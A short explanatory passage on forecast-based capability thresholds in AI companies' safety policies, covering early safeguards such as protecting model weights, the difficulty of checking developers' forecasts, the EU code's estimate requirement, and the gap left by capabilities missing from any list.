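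Because an expected speed-up is enough to meet the threshold, the company can act without first making the difficult measurement of an actual one. It can also start early on safeguards that take months to build, such as better protection against the theft of model weights. If it waited for proof, it might have the dangerous model before it had the protection.

The same flexibility makes a forecast hard for outsiders to check. A company can forecast slower progress to avoid the cost of safeguards, or faster progress to impress investors. The EU's code partly addresses this by requiring developers to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk level they have reached so far, and to justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties. Regulators can compare those estimates with what happens and learn which developers' forecasts to trust.

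A forecast trigger also covers only a capability that somebody has named. The company in this example can act early on automated research only because someone wrote down a threshold for it. If a capability is missing from every list, the first trigger will probably be a surprising test result or an incident, and the limits already in place will determine how much damage the capability does.
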